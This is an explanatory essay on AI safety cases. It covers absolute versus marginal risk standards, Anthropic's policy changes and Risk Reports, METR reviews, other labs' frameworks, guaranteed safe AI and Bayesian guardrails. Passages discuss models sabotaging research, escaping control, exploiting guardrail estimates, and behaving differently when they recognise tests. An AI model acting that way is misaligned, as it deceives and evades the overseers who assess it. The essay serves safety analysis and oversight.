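A comparison also needs a sound baseline. Lee and colleagues found that developers making marginal claims often use a "no worse than" baseline without stating whether the comparator itself has had a safety assessment. European rail law would not accept such a comparator as a reference system.

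### Three comparators

A developer can compare a new model with a world that lacks such models, with its own earlier model, or with competitors' models. The choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the yearly probability of some kind of attack depends on which AI models the attackers can use:

| Models available to attackers | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The new model only | 0.8% |
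| Competitors' models only | 0.9% |
| The new model and competitors' models | 1.0% |

The new model adds 0.7 percentage points if no other AI models exist, but only 0.1 points if the competitors' models already do. Someone living near a likely target would probably care more about the 1.0%.

The comparison with a world without the model measures what developers call uplift, the extra help the model gives people who want to do harm. This comparison needs a fixed date, because otherwise earlier models become part of the baseline and the test gets easier to pass as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks whether a model could replace the rare specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The baseline can be, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 likewise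 concentrated on harms that people could not cause with the tools available around 2021.

A comparison with the developer's previous model can get easier to pass with every release. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a developer infers that a new version is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two older versions that people have used safely for over a year. But these comparisons usually allow a margin. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the eighth may be nearly twice as risky as the first, even if every comparison succeeds.

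Lee and colleagues also describe a developer that infers its new language model is "safe and acceptable" because it matches widely used models on safety benchmarks. The scores support a claim that the model is no worse than the others on those benchmarks. But the others may be unsafe too, and their popularity is only weak evidence that they are safe.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same, until version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit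 to following alone.

The table summarizes both columns as they stand in version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026.

| What models can do | What developers should argue convincingly | What Anthropic says about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to meet this, but cannot guarantee it |
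| Replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons of this kind | The same, for better-resourced groups | Will apply at least its existing protections to more kinds of use |
| Sabotage organizations that rely on them | The models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Expects to meet this, but cannot guarantee it |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Neither users backed by leading states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but cannot guarantee a level of safety |

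In the last row, the recommendation is an absolute standard, while Anthropic's expectation for itself is relative to other companies. A company could be safer than all of its competitors and still not meet the absolute standard.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

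It is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 3 now calls for a strong argument instead of listing the exact controls that each future capability level will require, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a strong argument is.

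The policy still requires absolute assessments. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards for each type of threat. It must also say so if it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even where the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

By "marginal risk analysis", Anthropic means an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to proceed, it must also report:

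- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. These rules make a marginal argument more visible and harder to use, but they apply only after Anthropic itself decides that the industry's risk is high or that marginal analysis played a major role.

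An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying if necessary. This second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument. Like a reference system in rail safety, it requires the comparators to be good enough in absolute terms.

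Neither promise covers the situation that motivated the new policy, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It examines misalignment (roughly, models acting in ways that people who fully understood the situation would find clearly objectionable), automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. It raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, reports that the other two threats were also rated "low".

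The argument about misalignment is absolute in form, because competitors play no part in it. It divides the risk into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part,

risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

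Anthropic argues, for example, that severe, broad and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate its harm. Without numbers, a reader cannot combine these estimates into an overall risk. As thezvi points out, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The final rating is therefore an absolute claim without a stated threshold, unlike a British safety limit of 1 in 1,000 a year.

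Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", but remarks that its arguments would probably still support "very low" for overall risk. Overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so thezvi objects to this remark.

The part on new biological weapons does contain numbers. thezvi reports these estimates:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon;
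- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds;
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape.

Multiplying the factors gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. For ten groups, the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall figures that thezvi mentions. thezvi considers several of the inputs too low, and readers can identify this disagreement precisely because the inputs are stated as numbers. A model's own contribution would depend on how much it raises each factor. For instance, doubling the chance that an attempt succeeds would double the product.

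Absolute risk also depends on whether the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. thezvi adds that about 50,000 people were involved, and that the August report revised February's "very low" rating for this threat to "low". Anyone who had argued that a later model was no riskier than the February ones would have relied on a baseline that was riskier than its published rating indicated.

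The report describes both benefits and drawbacks of Anthropic's influence on the rest of the industry. As thezvi summarizes it, Anthropic accepts that its work accelerates AI development elsewhere, because other developers train their models on Claude's output, use Claude in their own research and learn from Anthropic's methods, and because its success attracts investment. The benefits the company lists include its safety research, its support for some safety laws and its delay in releasing a powerful model called Mythos Preview. It concludes that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweigh the drawbacks.

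This conclusion differs from a risk rating because a project with high absolute risk can pass a cost-benefit test if its expected benefits are high enough, and a project with low absolute risk can fail one. thezvi also observes that Anthropic cannot be objective about its own benefits.

### METR's reviews

METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models and their developers' risk assessments. Its reviews help to separate whether a risk is low from whether the developer has argued well that it is low.

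METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have such evidence.

The February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. This finding concerns the argument and does not establish that the risk was high. But a safety case has to persuade a reader who does not already trust its conclusion, and by METR's account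 this part of the report should not have persuaded such a reader.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the August report, which gave them less information than the earlier review had. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

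METR had much more access for its November assessment of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also judged that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible because the threshold measures speed. One way to cross it is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so two years' progress in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The danger the company has in mind is much more extreme. The report, as quoted by thezvi, describes a scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

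The baseline matters here too. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to that rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before. Anthropic's July revision says this would not cross the threshold, because a steady overall trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that by November, METR had found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

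The other way to cross the threshold is with models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The August report tested models on research problems that the company's staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. According to thezvi, an unreleased internal model, Model 2, found the root cause in 62.8% of cases, below the 85% that Anthropic associates with full replacement. The models could therefore be well short of replacing the staff while METR still had doubts about the pace of progress.

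Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If that is right, publishing the evidence for one company's absolute claim could increase the risk from its competitors.

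### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Other frameworks also combine absolute and comparative tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from highly capable models, but allowed the company to relax them if a competitor released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

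The last condition stops OpenAI from copying a careless competitor, but it would permit safeguards only slightly better than very poor ones. The condition on overall risk is therefore more important, and it is harder for outsiders to check.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required an adequate safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of capability. It also warned that its measures might protect society only if all relevant organizations offered similar protection, and that whether DeepMind adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning a year later.

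The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) puts the absolute test first. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria, so the limits can differ between developers.

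A developer need not arrange independent external evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with regard to that risk. The developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that model's risks are unacceptable. It also must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. These conditions make it hard to use a competitor's model as the reference when the competitor discloses little about it. As in the rail regulation, the comparison lets a developer reuse an earlier absolute judgement.

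### Does a competitor's risk reduce one's own?

The marginal-risk argument for continuing assumes that a developer's system adds little to risks that competitors will create anyway. Whether that is true depends on how the harm would happen.

A developer's claim that its model adds little risk may be true for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who cannot use one model may turn to another that is almost as good. In the earlier example, the new model adds only 0.1 percentage points to the probability of an attack once the competitors' models exist, and the competitors' models add only 0.2 points once the new model exists. These figures sum to 0.3 points, but together the models raise the probability by 0.9 points. Neither figure includes the other 0.6 points, because either the new model or the competitors' models would add them alone. If ten models were equally helpful, every developer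 could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing.

Accidents and misalignment are different. If one company's model sabotages that company's research, a competitor's model would not necessarily have done the same damage. Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or about 9.6%.

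The tenth system adds 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.91 percentage points, to the chance of a catastrophe. It would add 1 point if the nine competitors did not exist, so its developer can hardly cite them as an excuse. If each system's 1% risk is annual and constant, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe within ten years is about 63%.

The systems might not be independent, because developers that use similar training methods may make the same mistakes. Several systems would then tend to fail together. This can make the total lower than 9.6%, but a single undetected flaw could also affect the whole industry at once.

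Risks also add up under absolute limits. All ten developers could meet a limit of 1% and still leave society with a total risk of 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each would have to stay at about 0.1%, and adding an eleventh developer would require a stricter limit for everyone. The German rail rule allows each technical system only a share of the total risk. None of the frameworks described here divides the total in a comparable way.

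### Are competitors' risks unavoidable?

Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Yet its August report acknowledges that its own work helps other developers advance. thezvi adds that competitors push harder when they fall behind, and thinks OpenAI has reacted this way. To that extent, a competitor's risk results from the developer's own decisions, and a fair marginal analysis would count that part against the developer.

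A leading developer can also improve safety at other companies by publishing safety methods that they adopt, showing that strong safeguards are affordable, and supporting regulation. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is a clear improvement on its own and costs no more to implement, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. If several companies matched each other's safeguards in this way, competition could raise standards.

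### Would a pause help?

At the courier sites, whether a company's withdrawal makes people safer depends on how many of its deliveries a competitor takes over. Suppose two companies deliver parcels at Site A, one with the tunnel robot and the other with the bridge robot. The company with the tunnel robot withdraws after 375 hazard entries in 1,000 runs. If the other company takes over all its deliveries, the bridge robot causes 400 hazard entries in the next 1,000 runs, and people near the hazard zone are worse off. If it takes over only 900 of them and nobody makes the rest, there are 360 hazard entries. Withdrawal increases the danger only if the other company takes over more than about 94% of the runs.

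With AI, a pause might also change how competitors behave. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two other developers' systems each have a 3% chance, and the three risks are independent.

| After the careful developer pauses | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No pause, for comparison | 6.9% |
| The others stay at 3% | 5.9% |
| The others rise to 4%, having lost its safety research | 7.8% |
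| The others fall to 2.5%, with less pressure to race | 4.9% |

In this model, the pause increases the total risk if it raises each competitor's risk by more than about half a percentage point. Anthropic's collective-action argument assumes an effect of this kind, but its account of how it accelerates other developers fits the last row. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured them well enough to say which is larger, so the argument shows only that a pause might increase the total risk.

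A developer also has options between pausing and continuing. It might keep a model for internal use, as Anthropic plans to do with Model 2, or release it only to selected customers. A marginal analysis that compares continuing only with a complete halt omits these options, much as an optimality proof can omit the guarded crossing.

### When everyone makes the same argument

Even if the argument is sound for each developer, repeated use can raise the baseline. Suppose ten developers each pose a 1% risk, and one lets its risk rise to 2%. The others relax their safeguards until their risk is just below 2%, and each correctly states that it is safer than its worst competitor. The total risk rises from 9.6% to about 18%. If the first developer then looks no worse than average, it may feel free to let its risk rise further. A comparison with a fixed year, or an absolute ceiling, would reveal the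 increase.

Restraint by one developer still lowers the total risk. If one of the ten cuts its risk from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. If all ten do so, it falls to 1.0%. A developer that acts alone removes most of its own contribution, but it bears the whole burden of a reduction that benefits everyone, and it may lose customers to the other nine.

Anthropic says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. These bodies would decide who has to present a safety argument and whether it is adequate, and countries would harmonize their standards of evidence. A developer could then no longer cite a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to proceed, because the competitor would have to meet the same standard.

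## Which claim a safety case for advanced AI should demand

A third party that judges every developer's safety argument has to decide what the argument must establish. The usual definitions of a safety case suggest that it must show that a system meets a safety threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". Under the method in *Safety Cases* (2024), developers first argue that each part of an AI system has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then that the parts are unlikely to cause one together. A developer could make both arguments without knowing how safe the best possible system would be.

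People who cannot agree on a numerical limit may prefer to ask only that a developer do as well as anyone could. There are serious arguments for both the absolute and the relative demand.

### The argument for a threshold

The argument for a threshold has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a system causes depends on how often it fails, whatever the best possible policy would have done.
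2. The operator can usually choose not to deploy the system.
3. The operator should deploy it only if that is at least as good as not deploying it.
4. The system must therefore reach some minimum satisfaction probability.

Suppose each delivery is worth b, each hazard entry costs c, and not deploying is worth 0. If every run ends in a delivery or a hazard entry, a robot with satisfaction probability V is worth

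V · b − (1 − V) · c

per run. This is at least 0 when V ≥ c/(b + c). A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right if a hazard entry is 19 times as bad as a delivery is good. The optimum does not appear in the calculation.

The first premise is true only if the requirement separates failures by severity. A robot that blocks a footpath in 3% of runs does less harm than one that hits a worker in 3% of runs. Engineers can give each kind of failure its own requirement and threshold. They also have to consider how often the robot will run, since a failure probability of 0.05 means one failure every two years at ten runs a year, and 50,000 failures a year at a million. If the worker in danger gains nothing from the parcels, adding b and c hides an unfair exchange, which is a reason to limit that worker's risk separately. These complications affect the choice of threshold, but they don't make the distance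 from the best policy a measure of harm.

The second premise is more open to dispute. Suppose the parcels have to reach the depot, and a person carrying them succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in the hazard zone. If the harm is equally bad whether the robot or the person ends up there, the robot is at least as good as the person when V ≥ 0.9, whatever b and c are, so the threshold is now a baseline set by the person's success rate. If the only alternative at Site A is the old bridge robot, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.6, and the tunnel robot passes. An operator can therefore get a lenient threshold by leaving good alternatives out of the comparison. Marginal-risk arguments for frontier AI depend on the same step, because they assume that nobody can prevent competitors' systems.

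For advanced AI, keeping a model off the market may not prevent the harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a thief could steal a model that its developer uses only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control before its training is complete. The report considers a single project run by the US government and proposes that its technical teams present a safety case to an expert board at several checkpoints, including the start of training, the first internal use, and any later expansion of the model's access to data or other systems. The second premise is more plausible at the first checkpoint than at the last, because no one can steal a model before it has been trained.

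### The argument for optimality

Sometimes danger is unavoidable. An aircraft that has lost both engines is going to come down, and its emergency controller can only choose where. If the best available action gives a 0.3 probability of a safe landing, no action meets a threshold of 0.95, so the threshold gives the controller no guidance. The second premise of the threshold argument is false here, so the right standard is optimality, which requires the controller to choose the action with the highest probability of a safe landing.

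Even so, the passengers need to know how often such emergencies happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car with a main system for specified driving conditions and a backup for everything else. Monitors check whether the conditions still hold, and the backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules. Suppose the car needs its backup on one trip in 1,000, and the backup stops safely 80% of the time, the best any controller could do. The backup then fails on 0.02% of trips. If the car needs its backup on one trip in ten, the backup fails on 2% of trips. The backup is optimal in both cases, so the safety case also needs a safety threshold for the whole car.

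A second argument for optimality is that a threshold alone gives nobody a reason to improve a system that passes. The learned policy at Site B fails 20 more times in 1,000 runs than the best policy would, and a safety case that showed only that the policy meets the 0.95 threshold would omit this gap. ALARP exists partly to deal with this problem in other industries.

But pushing a system to reach the maximum can also be dangerous, because designers often have to replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure, and a measure that works well in ordinary conditions may fail once a system optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimizing. Errors in a model cause a similar problem. If the model of Site B wrongly gave a muddy track a success probability of 0.995, an optimizer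 would choose the track because of that error. A developer should report the shortfall from the best known policy, but should check why that policy appears better before pursuing the improvement.

Finally, there may be no defensible number for acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that every developer it assessed scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. If nobody can say how much risk is acceptable, promising the best achievable result may seem more honest.

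Even with that promise, someone has to judge which alternatives count and whether the best of them is good enough to use. Other industries have set numerical limits despite considerable uncertainty. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, and proposes that the project's board set comparable limits for AI. The board might, for example, tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of other harms. It would have to defend its choice in public, as a regulator does.

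### A combined demand

Both arguments can be satisfied by asking two questions in a fixed order. Does the policy meet a threshold that someone has justified? If so, how far does it fall short of the best known alternative? With π₁ for that alternative, the safety case should state

V(π) ≥ p and V(π) ≥ V(π₁) − ε.

The first inequality determines whether the system is acceptable. The second shows how much avoidable failure remains, which the developer should justify. Where nobody can compute V*, the second inequality can use the best known alternative instead of the optimum. The safety case should also quote any proven upper bound on V*.

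Neither inequality means much without its setting. According to *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, a safety claim has to specify the system, its intended use, the threats it must withstand and the assumptions behind it. The example is a charity's AI agent that handles donor records and has leaked nothing in 10,000 tests. Four claims might follow:

- nobody saw a leak in those tests;
- the agent passed the test suite;
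- the agent will not leak data in deployment;
- the agent cannot leak data.

The tests establish the first two claims. If deployment resembles the tests, they also support, with 95% confidence, a leak probability of at most about 0.0003 per task. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would still allow about two leaks a week. The tests fall far short of establishing the fourth claim, which would require something like a permission system that keeps the agent away from the records.

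A short template for the courier robots might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| System | Robot that always takes the tunnel | Learned policy, in the version tested |
| Use | Parcel runs from the start to the depot | The same |
| Requirement | Reach the depot without entering the hazard zone | The same |
| Model | MDP with bridge, tunnel and waiting | MDP with the guarded crossing |
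| Policies compared | All policies in the model | All policies in the model |
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Feasible? | No; the optimum is 0.625 | Yes; the optimum is 0.99 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0.625 | 0.97 |
| Best alternative in the model | None better | Optimal policy, 0.99 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.02, or 20 extra failures in 1,000 runs |
| Known alternatives outside the model | Build a guarded crossing, 0.99 | None stated |
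| Decision | Reject for this use | Accept, with a reason for the shortfall |

Someone who read only the shortfall row would prefer the robot at Site A. The threshold therefore has to come first, and no reduction in the shortfall should make up for missing the threshold. Without the row for alternatives outside the model, an operator could improve the claim by modeling fewer options.

If the operator at Site B had test runs instead of a trusted model, the satisfaction probability in the template should be a lower confidence bound. For the earlier test of 1,000 runs, that bound is just under 0.96. The template would also need a new entry after every round of retraining.

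### When no policy can meet the threshold

At Site A, a proof that 0.95 is infeasible rules out more training as a remedy and leaves three reasonable responses.

The operator can redesign the site or the robot. Of the changes considered earlier, good enough barriers in the tunnel or a guarded crossing would raise the optimum above 0.95, but an ice sensor alone would not.

The operator can also limit the conditions in which the robot is used. Suppose again that the bridge fails only when it is icy. A robot with an ice sensor misses the threshold if it has to deliver every day, but always succeeds if it goes out only on clear days. This restriction improves safety because the robot no longer makes the dangerous trips, but someone must still decide what happens to the parcels on icy days.

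If neither response works, the operator should not deploy the robot. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would allow deployment without making anyone safer. That change would be justified only if the original analysis had overstated the harm of a hazard entry, or if not deploying were worse than the operator had thought.

Developers of advanced AI will rarely have proof that a threshold is infeasible. More often, they will be unable to show whether their system meets it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends not going past the checkpoint in either case. Better evidence might allow a system that is safe but unproven to proceed, while a system whose threshold is infeasible needs a different design or use.

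### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to support their safety claims with mathematical guarantees, and argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in highly capable systems. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
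- a verifier, which establishes how reliably the system meets the specification in the world model.

The courier has simple versions of all three: its MDP, its reach-avoid requirement with a threshold of 0.95, and a program that checks certificates. The proposal extends this to systems that advise patients, manage data centers or write software. Verification doesn't require understanding how the AI system works inside. The verifier may produce a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

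Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models with a proven connection to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to methods that produce sound bounds on the probability of failure, with proofs short enough for a person to read.

The resulting guarantee is absolute in form, since it limits the probability of violating the specification whatever other systems do, but it holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that always meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

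The learned policy at Site B meets its requirement with probability 0.97 in the model, so model error can lower that probability by at most 0.02 before the policy misses the threshold. If a run takes ten steps, the model can be wrong with probability at most about 0.002 per step. Someone has to justify that bound with evidence from the site, because no proof about the model can establish it.

In response to the worry that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes these assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world can be modeled accurately.

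This last reply is the weakest, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might follow. Accidents can also happen without anyone having an accurate model. The point about explicit assumptions is stronger, because a reviewer can challenge an assumption only if someone has stated it, though a stated assumption may still be false.

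People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what each person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. This avoids guessing how likely each choice is, but it can make the threshold infeasible, just as the robot has no winning strategy if the caretaker may lock both doors. Specifications are also hard to write. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on facts about the user's life that no designer could list.

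The approach is more promising for narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Such a guarantee covers a safeguard around an AI system even when nobody can predict what the system will do.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where nobody knows which world model is right. Its method keeps many theories about the world and uses Bayes' rule to weight each one by its initial plausibility and how well it predicted the data. Before the AI system acts, a guardrail checks how likely the action is to cause harm according to the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible.

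Suppose three theories about a new crossing began with equal weights and now stand as follows:

| Theory | Present weight | Probability that a crossing ends in the hazard zone |
|---|---|---|
| Well built | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Poorly built | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| About to collapse | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The weighted average of the hazard probabilities is 0.022, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the crossing under a limit of 0.05. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories, and the bound is 0.10. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.40. Both bounds exceed the limit, so the cautious guardrail blocks the crossing in both cases.

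Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays within this bound throughout the run, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight. The proof does not assume that the data are independent. In the example, each initial weight was 1/3, so the confidence is about 85% for α = 0.05 and 98.5% for α = 0.005. More confidence requires keeping less likely theories, which usually makes the guardrail more restrictive.

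The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has a weight above zero, and this cannot be checked with any amount of data. If the crossing has a fault that none of the three theories describes, the proof does not apply.

The guardrails were tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds, in which a reward that was too high caused an explosion. With a small α, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 0.1 per action. If every action carried that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. As with shields, a limit on each action does not hold the whole run to the same limit. To keep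 the total below 0.05, each action's risk would have to be at most about 0.002.

When the guardrail rejected every action, the game ended. This preserves the absolute limit, whereas many shields fall back on the least dangerous action. But it works only if stopping is safe, so it would not work for the aircraft without engines.

Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method in practice. Computing the weights exactly is usually impossible for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the AI system proposing the actions might find errors in those estimates. They also do not yet have an upper limit on how often the guardrail would block harmless actions.

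### The measurement objection

All of these methods require someone to measure or prove something about the system. For frontier AI, that may be beyond anyone's present ability.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarized the state of the field after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concluded that quantitative and formal methods could not yet provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, and that tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. For example, one AI system consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. The report also found that measurements of AI risk generally lacked precision and repeatability, which forces developers to leave large safety margins.

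A failure can be too rare to show up in testing but still happen many times in use, as the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but ten million uses will produce about 100 failures.

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is even harder to assess. Suppose reviewers initially estimate a 20% chance that a model would cause serious harm in deployment, and want to reduce this to 0.1%. They need evidence that is about 250 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If a safe model passes their tests 99% of the time and a dangerous model that recognizes tests passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 18.5%. Repeating similar tests may add little, because a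 model that recognizes one of them will probably recognize the others.

Westover argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (30 November 2026) that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, even in theory. Westover opposes the proposal that outside auditors should halt a company's development whenever they find its safety case unconvincing. Without a mature science of risk assessment, the auditors would have to rely on judgment while facing strong pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to end up approving dangerous models.

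Westover also objects that the process would begin too late. A developer that plans to stop just before its models become dangerous needs to know where that point is and how well it can stop. Even a perfect test for dangerous deployments would not prevent someone from stealing the methods behind a model that its developer had decided not to release.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) places the difficulty in the questions an engineer has to answer before measuring anything. Safety engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they usually consider intended use, not attacks. Long argues that applying this method to a highly capable AI system raises unsolved problems about the nature of agency, which are studied in the field of "agent foundations".

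The courier shows why this might be so. Its boundary is the robot, and its operating conditions are the site. An AI agent that can write programs, hire people and start copies of itself has no obvious boundary. A boundary that excludes the copies leaves much of what the agent does out of the safety case, while one that includes everything the agent might influence makes the developer answer for things it cannot control. An agent that chooses its own methods may also leave the operating conditions that its safety case describes. Someone has to decide which events count as the system's failures before a threshold of 0.95 means much.

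### What remains of the demand

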